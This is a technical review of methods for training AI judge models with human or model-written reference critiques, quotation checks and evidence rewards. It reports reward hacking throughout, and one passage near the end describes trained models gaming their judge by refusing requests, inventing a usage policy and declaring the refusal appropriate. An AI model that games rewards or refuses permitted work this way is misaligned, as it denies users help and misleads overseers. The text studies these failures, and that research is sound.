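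RM-NLHF's main results are harder to attribute to human references. Its judges trained on 164,062 comparisons, and only those from HelpSteer3 had human critiques. For the rest, a learned grader predicted the critique's score. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues removed the critique reward from their seven-billion-parameter judge and changed nothing else, its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.2 points on all seven of their benchmarks.

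The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. But the first figure matches the average of only six of the seven benchmarks. The average of all seven is 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2.

In a smaller experiment, every comparison came from HelpSteer3 and had a human critique. Two judges, with seven and eight billion parameters, began to outperform versions rewarded only for their verdicts after about 70 of 150 training steps. This setup isolates the effect of human references better, but the test used HelpSteer3's own validation set.

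Zongqi Wang and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each version of their judge and compared the two models on the Arena Hard v2 prompts. Four AI models decided the winners. On average, the model trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52.33% of comparisons and the other won 39.41%, with the rest ties. It came out ahead with all four, but its lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and only 5.5 with Qwen3-Max, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The winning model wrote shorter answers, so the result is not explained by AI judges' frequent preference for longer ones.

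### Using the critiques to edit answers

Most of these tests measure verdicts, or a model trained on verdicts. Zongqi Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques had become more useful. For each problem, they had each judge write a critique of two answers, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce a new answer, allowing it to make only the changes specified in the critique.

| Critiques from | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena Hard v2 |
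|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only judge | 67.01% | 82.32% | 6.55% |
| RM-NLHF judge | 68.40% | 87.20% | 7.03% |

This is probably the best evidence that the critiques improved, because a program can check the results in mathematics and code, and a critique gets no credit for resembling a human one. The differences are small, however. A gain of 4.9 points on HumanEval+ is only eight of its 164 programming problems. Gemini is also much stronger than the model that wrote the answers. If it sometimes fixed errors that the critique had missed, against its instructions, the test would understate the difference between the judges.

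### Results from another team

The two methods did less well when a different team used them. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges with both as baselines for their own method. Their training data had 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only reward | 65.93 | 67.44 |
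| Rationale consistency | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |

Neither method clearly beat verdict-only training. When the team used the Gemma judges to train a language model, the two methods again did about as well as the verdict-only judge, and their largest advantage on three tests was 0.55 points.

There are reasons not to take this as a refutation. The rationale consistency judge could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, a fifth of what the others had, yet it nearly matched them. Li and colleagues had less reason to tune these methods than their own. They also updated only small sets of added weights, and ran Qwen3-4B without its usual reasoning stage. But RM-NLHF had all 60,000 comparisons, and its gain of 0.3 points on one model and loss of 0.2 on the other look like noise. The benefits the two Alibaba teams reported may therefore depend on larger judges,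 more human critiques or more thorough training.

Li and colleagues' own method, which also starts from human critiques, scored 69.22 and 70.32. So their results are evidence against these two ways of turning human critiques into a score, not against using human critiques.

### When the reference is incomplete or wrong

A judge gets no reward for a good reason that the annotators left out. In an example from Binghai Wang and colleagues, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One response assumed that the user meant Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. GPT-5 made all three of the annotators' points against that response. It also objected that the response had not considered Douglas Hurd, another of her ministers.

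An annotator had noted that Hurd's real first name was Douglas, but the splitting step discarded the remark as extraneous. GPT-5's rationale consistency was still 100%, because recall doesn't penalize extra reasons. Average precision would have fallen from 1 to 0.81, because GPT-5 listed this objection second of four. A judge trained on average precision would learn to move the objection to the end or leave it out.

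The reference can also be disputed. The user who wanted ads for Tips wrote only "count limit 100", and the annotators took this to mean characters. If it meant words, Response A complies, since its four slogans total about 65 words, and the third human point is wrong. A judge that read the limit as words and said both responses complied would get no credit for that, while o3 would still get credit for saying that A broke the limit. Binghai Wang and colleagues call it a "word-count constraint" at one point, although their list of human points refers to characters.

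The splitting step drops statements on which annotators conflict, so some disagreements never reach the reference. This keeps the lists consistent, but a judge gets no reward for addressing a question that divided the annotators. Zongqi Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that HelpSteer3's critiques may suit readers in other regions or cultures less well.

A critique can also match the reference and still contain false statements. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to reference critiques in general, and the prompts that the two Alibaba teams published support it. Binghai Wang and colleagues give the matching model two lists of reasons, and Zongqi Wang and colleagues give theirs two critiques. Neither model sees the responses that the judge was comparing, so neither can check the critique against them. Suppose o3 had written that A breaks the limit because one slogan runs to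 300 characters. No slogan is nearly that long, but the human list says only that A exceeds 100 characters, so the invented figure would probably not have lowered o3's score.

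## Replacing human references with models

Most preference data has labels but no written reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues lacked written reasons for 78% of the comparisons they used to train their main judges. For those comparisons, they used a model to predict the score a critique would have earned against a human reference. Other teams use models to write the missing points or the whole reference.

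### Predicting the score

The predictor, MetaRM, is a copy of the judge whose final layer gives a single number instead of words. It reads the request, the two responses and the judge's critique. Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer3, where they could calculate the right answer: 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and $1+\lambda$ for a right one whose critique also matched the human critique well enough. On the remaining data, a right verdict earns

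$$1 + \max(0,\ \hat{R} - 1)$$

where $\hat{R}$ is MetaRM's prediction, and a wrong verdict earns 0. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the verdict is right and MetaRM predicts 1.3, the judge earns 1.3. If MetaRM predicts 0.8, the judge still earns 1, because the label shows that the verdict was right. MetaRM can therefore add a bonus but cannot overrule the label.

Unlike the grader that matches critiques to human ones, MetaRM is given the responses, so it could in principle penalize false statements. But it was trained on scores that ignored whether statements were true, so it would learn to penalize false ones only if they tended to appear in critiques that matched the human ones poorly.

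The judge's critiques change as it trains, so a MetaRM trained only on early critiques becomes less accurate. To prevent this, the team updates MetaRM at every training step on the judge's latest HelpSteer3 critiques before using it to score the judge's other critiques. On HelpSteer3's validation set, the updated MetaRM stayed accurate throughout training, while a fixed one gradually got worse.

To test the idea, Zongqi Wang and colleagues split HelpSteer3 in half and ignored the human critiques in one half. Rewarding judges with the updated MetaRM on that half worked about as well as using human critiques on both. The table shows the judges' average accuracy on seven benchmarks for each reward tried on the half without human critiques. On the other half, every judge earned the usual reward for matching human critiques.

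| Reward where there was no human critique | 7B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Fixed MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated MetaRM, ignoring the label | 55.8 | 61.4 |

Updating the MetaRM helped by less than a point, and each judge improved on only five of the seven benchmarks. About three-quarters of the 8B judge's gain came from RewardBench 2. Updating too fast, with twice the learning rate and two passes per step, lowered the 7B judge's score to 54.1, below the version with a fixed MetaRM. Ignoring the label slightly helped the 7B judge but cut the 8B judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.0 to 35.6.

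The first row of the table is for a mixture of critique rewards on some comparisons and verdict-only rewards on the rest. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that this mixture did worse than using verdict-only rewards throughout, even though it is the obvious option when human critiques run out. They call the result catastrophic and attribute it to conflicting reward signals, but they did not test that explanation. They show the comparison with verdict-only training only in a chart.

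They also tried training MetaRM on the label-only data, treating every correct verdict there as deserving half the bonus. They concluded that training on HelpSteer3 alone worked better, but the two versions scored almost the same across all seven benchmarks, at 63.4% and 63.3%.

### Writing the missing points

A predicted score shows how well the judge did but not what it left out. Li and colleagues' method, EnGRICH, instead predicts the key points that a good critique should make. One model, the list-writer, reads the request and both responses and lists one to five of these points, without seeing the label or any critique. A second model, the checker, compares the judge's critique with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

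In an example from the checker's instructions, Response B gives 3009.6 as the product of 50, 4.18 and 12. The correct product is 2508, and the key point is that B got it wrong. A critique that gives the correct figure matches the point. One that only calls B less detailed misses it, and one that says B calculated correctly misstates it. A critique that partly covers the point counts as missing it, unless it contradicts the point.

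If a critique matches $m$ points, misses $u$ and misstates $e$, its score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three of five points and misses the other two scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it misses one of those two and misstates the other, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. A misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one because it reduces both precision, $m/(m+e)$, and recall, $m/(m+u+e)$, while a missing point reduces only recall. A critique that matches no points scores 0 whether it misstates them or misses them.

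The judge's reward is $1 + 0.5q$ for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so these two critiques would earn 1.375 and about 1.33. Eight right verdicts on the same pair now usually earn different rewards, so the judge can learn from the differences.

### Learning what belongs on the list

Training for both the list-writer and the checker starts from human critiques. Li and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Max, a larger model, turn the reasons people gave for 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into lists of key points, and trained the list-writer to produce similar lists from the responses alone. Qwen3.7-Max also labelled sample critiques to train the checker.

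The checker then stays fixed, but the list-writer goes on learning alongside the judge. It writes several lists for each comparison, and the checker scores the judge's critiques against each list. A list earns more if it ranks the critiques in the right order:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \log \sigma(q_i - q_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains the pairs in which critique $i$ should rank above critique $j$, $q_i$ and $q_j$ are their scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a list gives the better critique 0.75 and the worse one 0.25, its reward is about −0.47. The reward falls to −0.69 if the two scores are equal and to −0.97 if they are reversed.

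On HelpSteer3, critiques with right verdicts should rank above those with wrong ones, and a list based on the human reasons determines the order within each group. On the other 48,000 comparisons, only the verdict determines the order. The list-writer can therefore earn a reward for a key point that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, even if the point has nothing to do with why people preferred the response. For example, if critiques that praised length usually ended in the right verdict, a point about length would be rewarded. Only the list-writer's initial training and its continued practice on HelpSteer3 keep its points based on human reasons.

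### When every verdict is wrong

If all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the judge learns nothing. EnGRICH then picks one of the eight judgements at random and shows the judge its critique again, with the key points and the checker's labels. The judge writes a new critique and verdict without seeing the correct verdict. Because a model wrote the key points, the judge is told to check them against the responses.

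If the new verdict is right, the new judgement replaces the old one. Suppose its critique scores 0.75, so its reward is 1.375, while the other seven judgements get 0. EnGRICH subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the new judgement has an advantage of about +1.20 and each of the others about −0.17. Training then treats the new judgement as if the judge had written it without help, so that the judge learns to find those points itself.

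The test for accepting a revision is weak because it requires a correct verdict but not a better critique. With only two possible verdicts, the judge may just switch to the other one, and a correct verdict with a poor critique then gets a large positive advantage. Li and colleagues measured what happens without revisions, but not whether a guided revision works better than one more ordinary attempt.

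### EnGRICH's results

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training on all seven benchmarks for both models that Li and colleagues trained. Scores rose by an average of 3.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen3-4B gained most on HREF, which tests agreement with people about how well responses follow instructions. Its score there rose from 56.2 to 62.6.

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time. In the table, accuracy is the average over the seven benchmarks. "Flawed" is the percentage of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose critiques had an F1 of 0.5 or less against the human core arguments, as graded by GPT-5.5.

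| Version | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B flawed | Gemma accuracy | Gemma flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.22 | 28.09 | 70.32 | 17.14 |
| No guided revision | 68.26 | 30.48 | 69.29 | 19.92 |
| No reward for critique score | 66.94 | 34.17 | 68.15 | 25.81 |
| Critique supervision on HelpSteer3 only | 67.19 | 32.72 | 67.36 | 22.14 |
| List-writer fixed after initial training | 66.24 | 33.85 | 66.68 | 23.02 |

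Keeping the list-writer fixed reduced accuracy the most. Both judges then scored close to the 65.93 and 67.44 they reached with verdict-only training. Most of EnGRICH's accuracy advantage therefore depends on a stage that learns from labels alone on four-fifths of the data. This stage also reduced flawed critiques, which suggests that it did more than find convenient predictors of the label. But that test used HelpSteer3, the only dataset where human reasons continued to guide the list-writer.

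The fourth row resembles the mixture that Zongqi Wang and colleagues found so harmful, but it beat verdict-only training by 1.3 points on Qwen3-4B and was practically level with it on Gemma. The set-ups differ in several ways. Li and colleagues supervised critiques on a fifth of the data instead of half, gave partial credit instead of an all-or-nothing bonus, and kept guided revision on the HelpSteer3 comparisons. Mixing the two rewards is evidently not always a mistake, but nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

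Li and colleagues also compared critiques only where every judge had reached the right verdict, so that accuracy gave no judge an advantage. GPT-5.5 split each critique into claims and matched them one-to-one with the human points. EnGRICH's critiques agreed with the human ones more than any rival's did, but the F1 scores were only 18% for Qwen3-4B and 19% for Gemma. Without the reward for critique scores, the F1 scores were 14% and 15%. Even the best of these judges mostly made different points from the annotators, or made the same points too vaguely to get full credit.

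EnGRICH's critiques also led to better answers when two other models used them for editing. But each judge first chose which two of eight answers to critique, so some of that gain may come from that choice.

The Gemma judges then served as reward models for a small language model. The clearest result comes from IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions exactly. The model scored 84.84% before training, 83.73% after training with the verdict-only judge, and 87.06% after training with EnGRICH's judge. Training with EnGRICH's judge also gave the best results on two tests of general answers and creative writing, beating the verdict-only judge by about two points on each.

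### Claims outside the list

Under EnGRICH, a fabricated claim that concerns none of the key points does not lower a critique's score. The checker can see both responses, but it only labels the points on the list. Suppose that the list for the Tips advertisements contains the four human points. A critique that matches three and misses one scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it also falsely says that Response A is full of spelling mistakes, it still scores 0.86. With nine such fabrications the score would be the same, whereas the F1 used in RM-NLHF would fall to 0.375. In the experiments, EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other judges, so there was no obvious padding.

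A mistaken key point can do more harm than an omitted one. Suppose the list says that A breaks a limit of 100 characters, but a judge reads the limit as 100 words and says that A obeys it. If the judge matches the other three points, it scores 0.75 for contradicting the list on this one, but would have scored 0.86 by leaving it out. A judge may therefore learn to avoid disputed points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the list and the checker being right and does not rule out reward hacking.

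### References from Gemini

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to write every reference. For HelpSteer3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro merges the three annotators' comments into one critique and must treat their findings as true. For data with only labels, Gemini is given the two responses and the correct verdict, and explains why the winner is better.

A critique grader then identifies the decisive reasons in the reference and checks whether the judge's critique contains them, giving a yes or no answer. For example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one response offers comfort while the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. A judge that prefers the first because it uses bullet points has chosen correctly, but the grader should reject its critique if the decisive reason in the reference is empathy.

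Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness as the share of right verdicts whose critiques the grader rejects:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{right verdicts with rejected critiques}}{\text{all right verdicts}}$$

They also calculate a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which the judge gets both the verdict and the critique right. Qwen3-14B chose correctly in 74.1% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, but 40.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity score is 0.741 × 0.600, or 44.5%.

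The table gives spurious correctness, in per cent, for some of the tested judges, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. RewardBench 2 tests factual accuracy, safety and other qualities, and PPE-Preference records people's choices between chatbot answers.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
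| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

These rates depend heavily on the grader and the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on HelpSteer3 is 12.4% here but was 26.10% when Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared its core arguments with the annotators' own words. Comparisons between judges under one grader are safer. Lai and colleagues say that reasoning before answering reduces spurious correctness, and it did for GPT-5, Claude and a small Qwen model. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher rates with thinking than without on all three benchmarks.

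### Equal accuracy, different training results

The last two judges in the table were almost equally accurate. RRM-32B, a specialised judge, was correct in 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% of comparisons on the three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, was correct in 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%.

Lai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with each judge, using the same requests and settings. Each copy earned +1 when its judge preferred its answer to a fixed answer from another model and −1 otherwise, and an answer that was much longer than the fixed one automatically lost. Rewards rose steadily with both judges. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge also kept improving on tests of general conversation, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

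This is strong evidence that a judge can be accurate on benchmarks and still have a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that bad critiques caused the collapse, because the two judges differ in size and training as well as in spurious correctness. For example, RRM-32B might have been easier to fool with answers unlike any in the benchmarks. Changing only the reward used to train the judge is a better test.

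### Training with Gemini's references

Lai and colleagues made that comparison with judges based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The R-Align judges received a reward of 1 only if the verdict was correct and the grader accepted the critique, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than RM-NLHF or EnGRICH, where a correct verdict with a poor critique still receives 1. Gemini was too expensive to call throughout training, so the open model gpt-oss-120b graded the critiques.

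The table shows each judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 and the scores of a Qwen3-8B model trained with that judge. Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.2 on the four tests of mathematics, science and code and 53.9 on all eight tests.

| Judge | Judge's training reward | Spurious (%) | Maths, science and code | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 45.8 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
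| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 44.6 | 59.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Align | 34.6 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 40.0 | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 46.9 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | R-Align | 29.2 | 63.4 | 61.7 |

For the larger judge, verdict-only training increased spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, and R-Align reduced it. Binghai Wang and colleagues, using human references, had also found that verdict-only training made critiques worse. R-Align made little difference to verdicts. It beat verdict-only training by 3.9 points for the larger judge on RewardBench 2, but the two were within a point of each other in every other comparison.

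The models trained with R-Align judges nevertheless did better on average, by 2.1 and 2.3 points. The scores in mathematics, science and code are especially useful because they do not depend on another judge. Training with any judge in the table lowered Qwen3-8B's scores in these subjects, but the R-Align judges lowered them less than the verdict-only ones. With the smaller judges, though, R-Align did no better in these subjects than leaving the judge untrained. The trained model also scored lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions, with R-Align (26.9) than with the verdict-only judge (30.3). Lai and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

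They also compared seven judges, including RRM-32B. The judges' fidelity scores on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the average results of the models trained with those judges, while their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.366. With seven judges, rough 95% intervals run from 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. The judges' accuracies all fell between about 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Fidelity was the better predictor among these judges, but six of them were versions of the same two Qwen models.

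### Explaining a known answer

When a dataset has only labels, Gemini's references are themselves after-the-fact justifications. Lai and colleagues told Gemini to explain why the response the label favoured was better, not to decide the winner itself. If it found no important difference, it had to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. A label from a careless click would therefore get a reference as confidently worded as any other, and the judge would have to give the same trivial reason to earn its reward.

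When Gemini 3 Pro judged the PPE-Preference comparisons without seeing the labels, it agreed with only 62.7% of the labels. In the other 37% of comparisons, it preferred one response as a judge and then wrote a reference explaining why the other was better. Some of those references may describe a real reason that Gemini had overlooked, but the method does not distinguish them from rationalisations.

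Gemini 3 Pro, which gets the best scores, also writes the references and grades the critiques. Its 1.6% on PPE-Preference is hard to take at face value, because people's reasons for choosing between chatbot answers vary widely and the dataset doesn't record them. When Gemini 3 Pro's verdict as a judge matches the label, its reasons are probably much the same as those it gave when writing the reference. The advantage doesn't seem to extend to other Gemini models, since GPT-5 with thinking had lower rates than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks.

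Lai and colleagues accept that a preference can have several valid explanations, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models from different companies mostly agree with the references. This agreement makes the references unlikely to be arbitrary, but models can all make the same mistake about why people prefer something. The HelpSteer3 references are safer because they start from what annotators wrote, and a small check against human graders also used HelpSteer3. Self-grading can't explain the gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, since neither is a Gemini model.

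### Copying a stronger judge's reasoning

A judge can also learn by imitating a stronger model, without anyone scoring its critiques. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b's scores for single answers as correct and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained further with a reward for accurate scores.

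Copying how the stronger judge worked through an answer was essential, and its scores alone were not enough. Reasoning judges that trained only on the reward were not an adequate substitute, and giving the non-reasoning judges evaluation criteria written by gpt-oss-120b was not enough either.

Training judges to copy human critiques has had more mixed results. When Li and colleagues trained judges to imitate HelpSteer3's critiques and verdicts, average accuracy rose from 63.10% to 65.20% for Gemma but fell from 62.91% to 61.41% for Qwen3-4B. HelpSteer3's short explanations may leave out most of the steps a model would need to copy.

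Liu and colleagues measured success by gpt-oss-120b's scores, which proved to be a poor guide to quality. The language models trained with reasoning judges scored very well by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate.

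## Checking claims against the responses: quoted evidence and penalties for false statements

A grader has to read the responses to tell whether a critique's claim about them is false. Comparing the critique with a reference shows only whether the reference contains a similar claim. A reasonable objection missing from the reference, like GPT-5's about Douglas Hurd, would fail that comparison, and so would an invented complaint about spelling mistakes in the Tips advertisements.

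| Claim about the Tips advertisements | Matches a human point? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A never names Tips | Yes | Yes |
| B labels its three options | No | Yes |
| A is full of spelling mistakes | No | No |
| A breaks the limit with a slogan of 300 characters | Yes, apart from the figure | The figure is false |
| B's emoji add appeal | No | A matter of taste |

Reading the responses cannot settle the last claim. For the others, training can reward the judge for quoting the responses or penalize it for making false claims about them.

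### Three checks on a quotation

A quotation in a critique has to pass three checks, each harder than the one before:

1. The quoted words occur in one of the responses.
2. They occur in the response that the judge attributes them to.
3. They support the claim that the judge is making.

The first two need only string matching, in which a program searches a text for an exact sequence of characters. The program should ignore capitalization and formatting marks. It should also require quotes to have a minimum length, because short phrases often occur in both responses. For example, both sets of Tips advertisements contain "and conquer".

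Some systems accept inexact quotations. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) ties each quotation to a particular segment of a document and accepts it if an automatic similarity score reaches 0.9. This allows harmless slips, but a quotation with a wrong number could also pass, because two sentences that differ only in a number can be very similar.

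The third check needs a model to read the text. This can be a general language model or an entailment model, which is a smaller model trained to decide whether one text supports another. Such checks can work well when the model is given the relevant evidence. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), a language model agreed with human reviewers on whether retrieved text supported a claim for 61 of 67 claims.

The table applies the three checks to claims that a judge might make about the advertisements.

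| Claim | Quotation | Occurs? | Right response? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tells readers to give in to stress | "let stress win" | Yes | Yes | No, the word before it is "Don't" |
| B uses the idea of playing in advance | "Play your game in advance" | Yes | No, it is from A | |
| B stays within the limit | "Under 100 Characters" | Yes | Yes | No, it is only B's own heading |
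| A breaks the limit | A's first slogan, in full | Yes | Yes | Only after counting |
| B labels its options | "Option 1 (Benefit-focused)" | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it hardly matters |
| A never names Tips | None possible | | | |

The third check has to include the surrounding text because an entailment model given only "let stress win" might well accept the claim in the first row.

A's first slogan has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them. A quotation gives the checker the right text, but the checker must still count the characters. Language models and entailment models are both unreliable at counting characters, so a short program would be a better checker for that claim.

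Claims about omissions are even harder to check, because there is nothing to quote. A program can search A for "Tips" and confirm that the name is missing, but searching B for one phrase can't prove that B left out the idea of playing in advance, because the idea can be worded in other ways. A, for example, also uses "ahead of time" and "beforehand".

A quotation alone can support only one of the annotators' four reasons, the complaint about hashtags. Two of the others concern omissions, and one requires counting. A bonus for each accurate quotation would encourage a judge to write about hashtags, labels and headings, but give it little reason to mention the missing product name.

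### Judges that quote

Some judges already quote the responses. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tell their judge to put direct quotations from each response in separate marked fields, and paraphrases in others. Each quotation field names the response it quotes, so a few lines of code could perform the first two checks.

However, RM-R1's reward does not depend on what it quotes in these fields. It earns 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for following the required format and found that this made no significant difference. The judge had already learned the format by copying critiques from stronger models.

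In one example from the RM-R1 paper, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and one response listed eleven. A version of the judge trained without copying stronger models praised the list as relevant and comprehensive. RM-R1 itself quoted two of the symptoms, "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", and said they are not typical of the disease. Because it quoted them, a reader can quickly find both in the list and look them up.

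The critique is at least partly doubtful, because sickled cells can block the small blood vessels that supply the retina, and damage to eyesight is a known complication of sickle cell disease. Both quotations are accurate, apart from a capital letter each, and come from the right response. They prove that the response listed these symptoms, but not that it was wrong to do so.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of rewarding a judge for quoting evidence. Chen and colleagues tested the effects of writing evaluation criteria first, sorting requests by type, and copying stronger models, but they did not compare judges that quoted with judges that didn't. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

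### Verified quotes in question answering and debate

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained to answer questions and support each answer with a passage from a web page. Whenever GopherCite starts a quotation, the program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the source, which guarantees that the quotation passes the first check. Even without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training on good examples.

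For the third check, people rated whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. GopherCite then trained on their ratings and preferences using RLHF. Its answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

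Menick and colleagues stress that a supported answer can still be false, because the web page may be wrong or the passage may be misleading out of context. A judge that quotes a response has an easier task in one respect, because the response is the best possible source on its own contents. But quoting it doesn't show whether those contents are correct. If a response gives 3009.6 as the answer to a multiplication, the judge can prove that by quoting the figure, but still has to do the multiplication to show that the figure is wrong.

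GopherCite also writes its answer first and finds the quotation afterwards. Menick and colleagues do not claim that the quotation explains why the model gave that answer. A judge trained the same way could settle on a verdict and then look for lines to quote in support of it.

An experiment on debate suggests how misleading accurate quotations can be. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave language models a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. A reader who could not see the story chose an answer after reading the models' arguments. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and readers had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

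| Who argued | AI readers correct | Human readers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 60% |
| One model, for the right answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two models, one for each answer | 76% | 88% |

The lone model had the same quotation tool as the two debaters, but AI readers who saw only its side did little better than guessing. Selecting the lone model's most persuasive arguments made the readers less accurate, while selecting both debaters' most persuasive arguments made them more accurate. A program can verify that a quotation is real, but only an opponent or a reader with the whole text can point out what the quotation omits.

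A critique that defends a verdict chosen in advance is much like the lone model's argument. But a critique grader has one advantage over Khan's readers because it can see both responses in full.

### Rewards for citing evidence

Rewards for evidence are more common in question answering. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a method that trains models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The model receives both useful and irrelevant documents. It writes a plan, lists the documents it will rely on, reasons from them and gives its answer.

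CRAFT rewards the format, the answer, the list of documents and the reasoning. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of documents the model lists and $\mathcal{S}^*$ the set it actually needs, the citation reward is

$$R_{\text{gold}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{E} = \mathcal{S}^* \\ 0.5 & \text{if they overlap but differ} \\ 0 & \text{if they do not overlap} \end{cases}$$

A program can compute this from the document numbers. A larger language model then checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, cites only listed documents, leads to the answer, and makes claims that the cited documents support. The last check corresponds to the third check on a quotation. The reward for reasoning is the share of these four checks that it passes.

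The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the accepted answer, and its reasoning counts as faithful if the checking model rates it consistent overall.

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Faithful before | Faithful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% | 53.1% | 58.5% | 83.9% |
| HotpotQA | 56.5% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |
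| 2WikiMHQA | 57.9% | 78.2% | 76.9% | 96.8% |

These large gains show that rewarding evidence can work without making answers worse. But they come from all four rewards together, so the citation reward's contribution is unknown. The model that rated faithfulness had also supplied part of the training reward, so the faithfulness scores in the last column are less impressive than the gains in correct answers.

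The citation reward also has a loophole. A model that lists every document always earns at least 0.5 for its citations, and it can then cite any document without going outside its list. A judge that received partial credit for quoting any relevant passage could similarly earn it by quoting most of both responses.

Applying CRAFT's citation reward to judges would also require someone to mark the decisive passages in each pair of responses. HelpSteer3 has written reasons but no such marks. Entailment checks don't need them, because they only compare a claim with the text offered to support it.

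*EvidenceRL* (2026) uses such checks and gives grounding in the evidence twice the weight of a correct answer. If each part of its reward runs from 0 to 1, a fully grounded wrong answer can earn 3 points, while a right answer that the evidence contradicts earns 2. It also scores each piece of reasoning by the single source that most strongly supports or contradicts it. If one source supported the reasoning at 0.9 and another contradicted it at 0.8, only the first would affect the score.

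*Veri-R1* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of an evidence reward. It trained a small Qwen model to check factual claims, with and without a reward for finding the right evidence. The model's evidence score improved steadily only with the reward. Even then, the share of answers that covered all the right evidence fell sharply after sixty steps unless training also used a weighting that steered the model towards correct answers with sound justifications. The paper concludes that the model had found a shortcut to the verdict.

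A model can also get better at citing evidence without being rewarded for it. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trained a model only to decide whether a document supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. The model saw no citations in training. When it was later asked to cite passages, its choices matched human-marked evidence better than the untrained model's did (F1 of 0.564 against 0.493).

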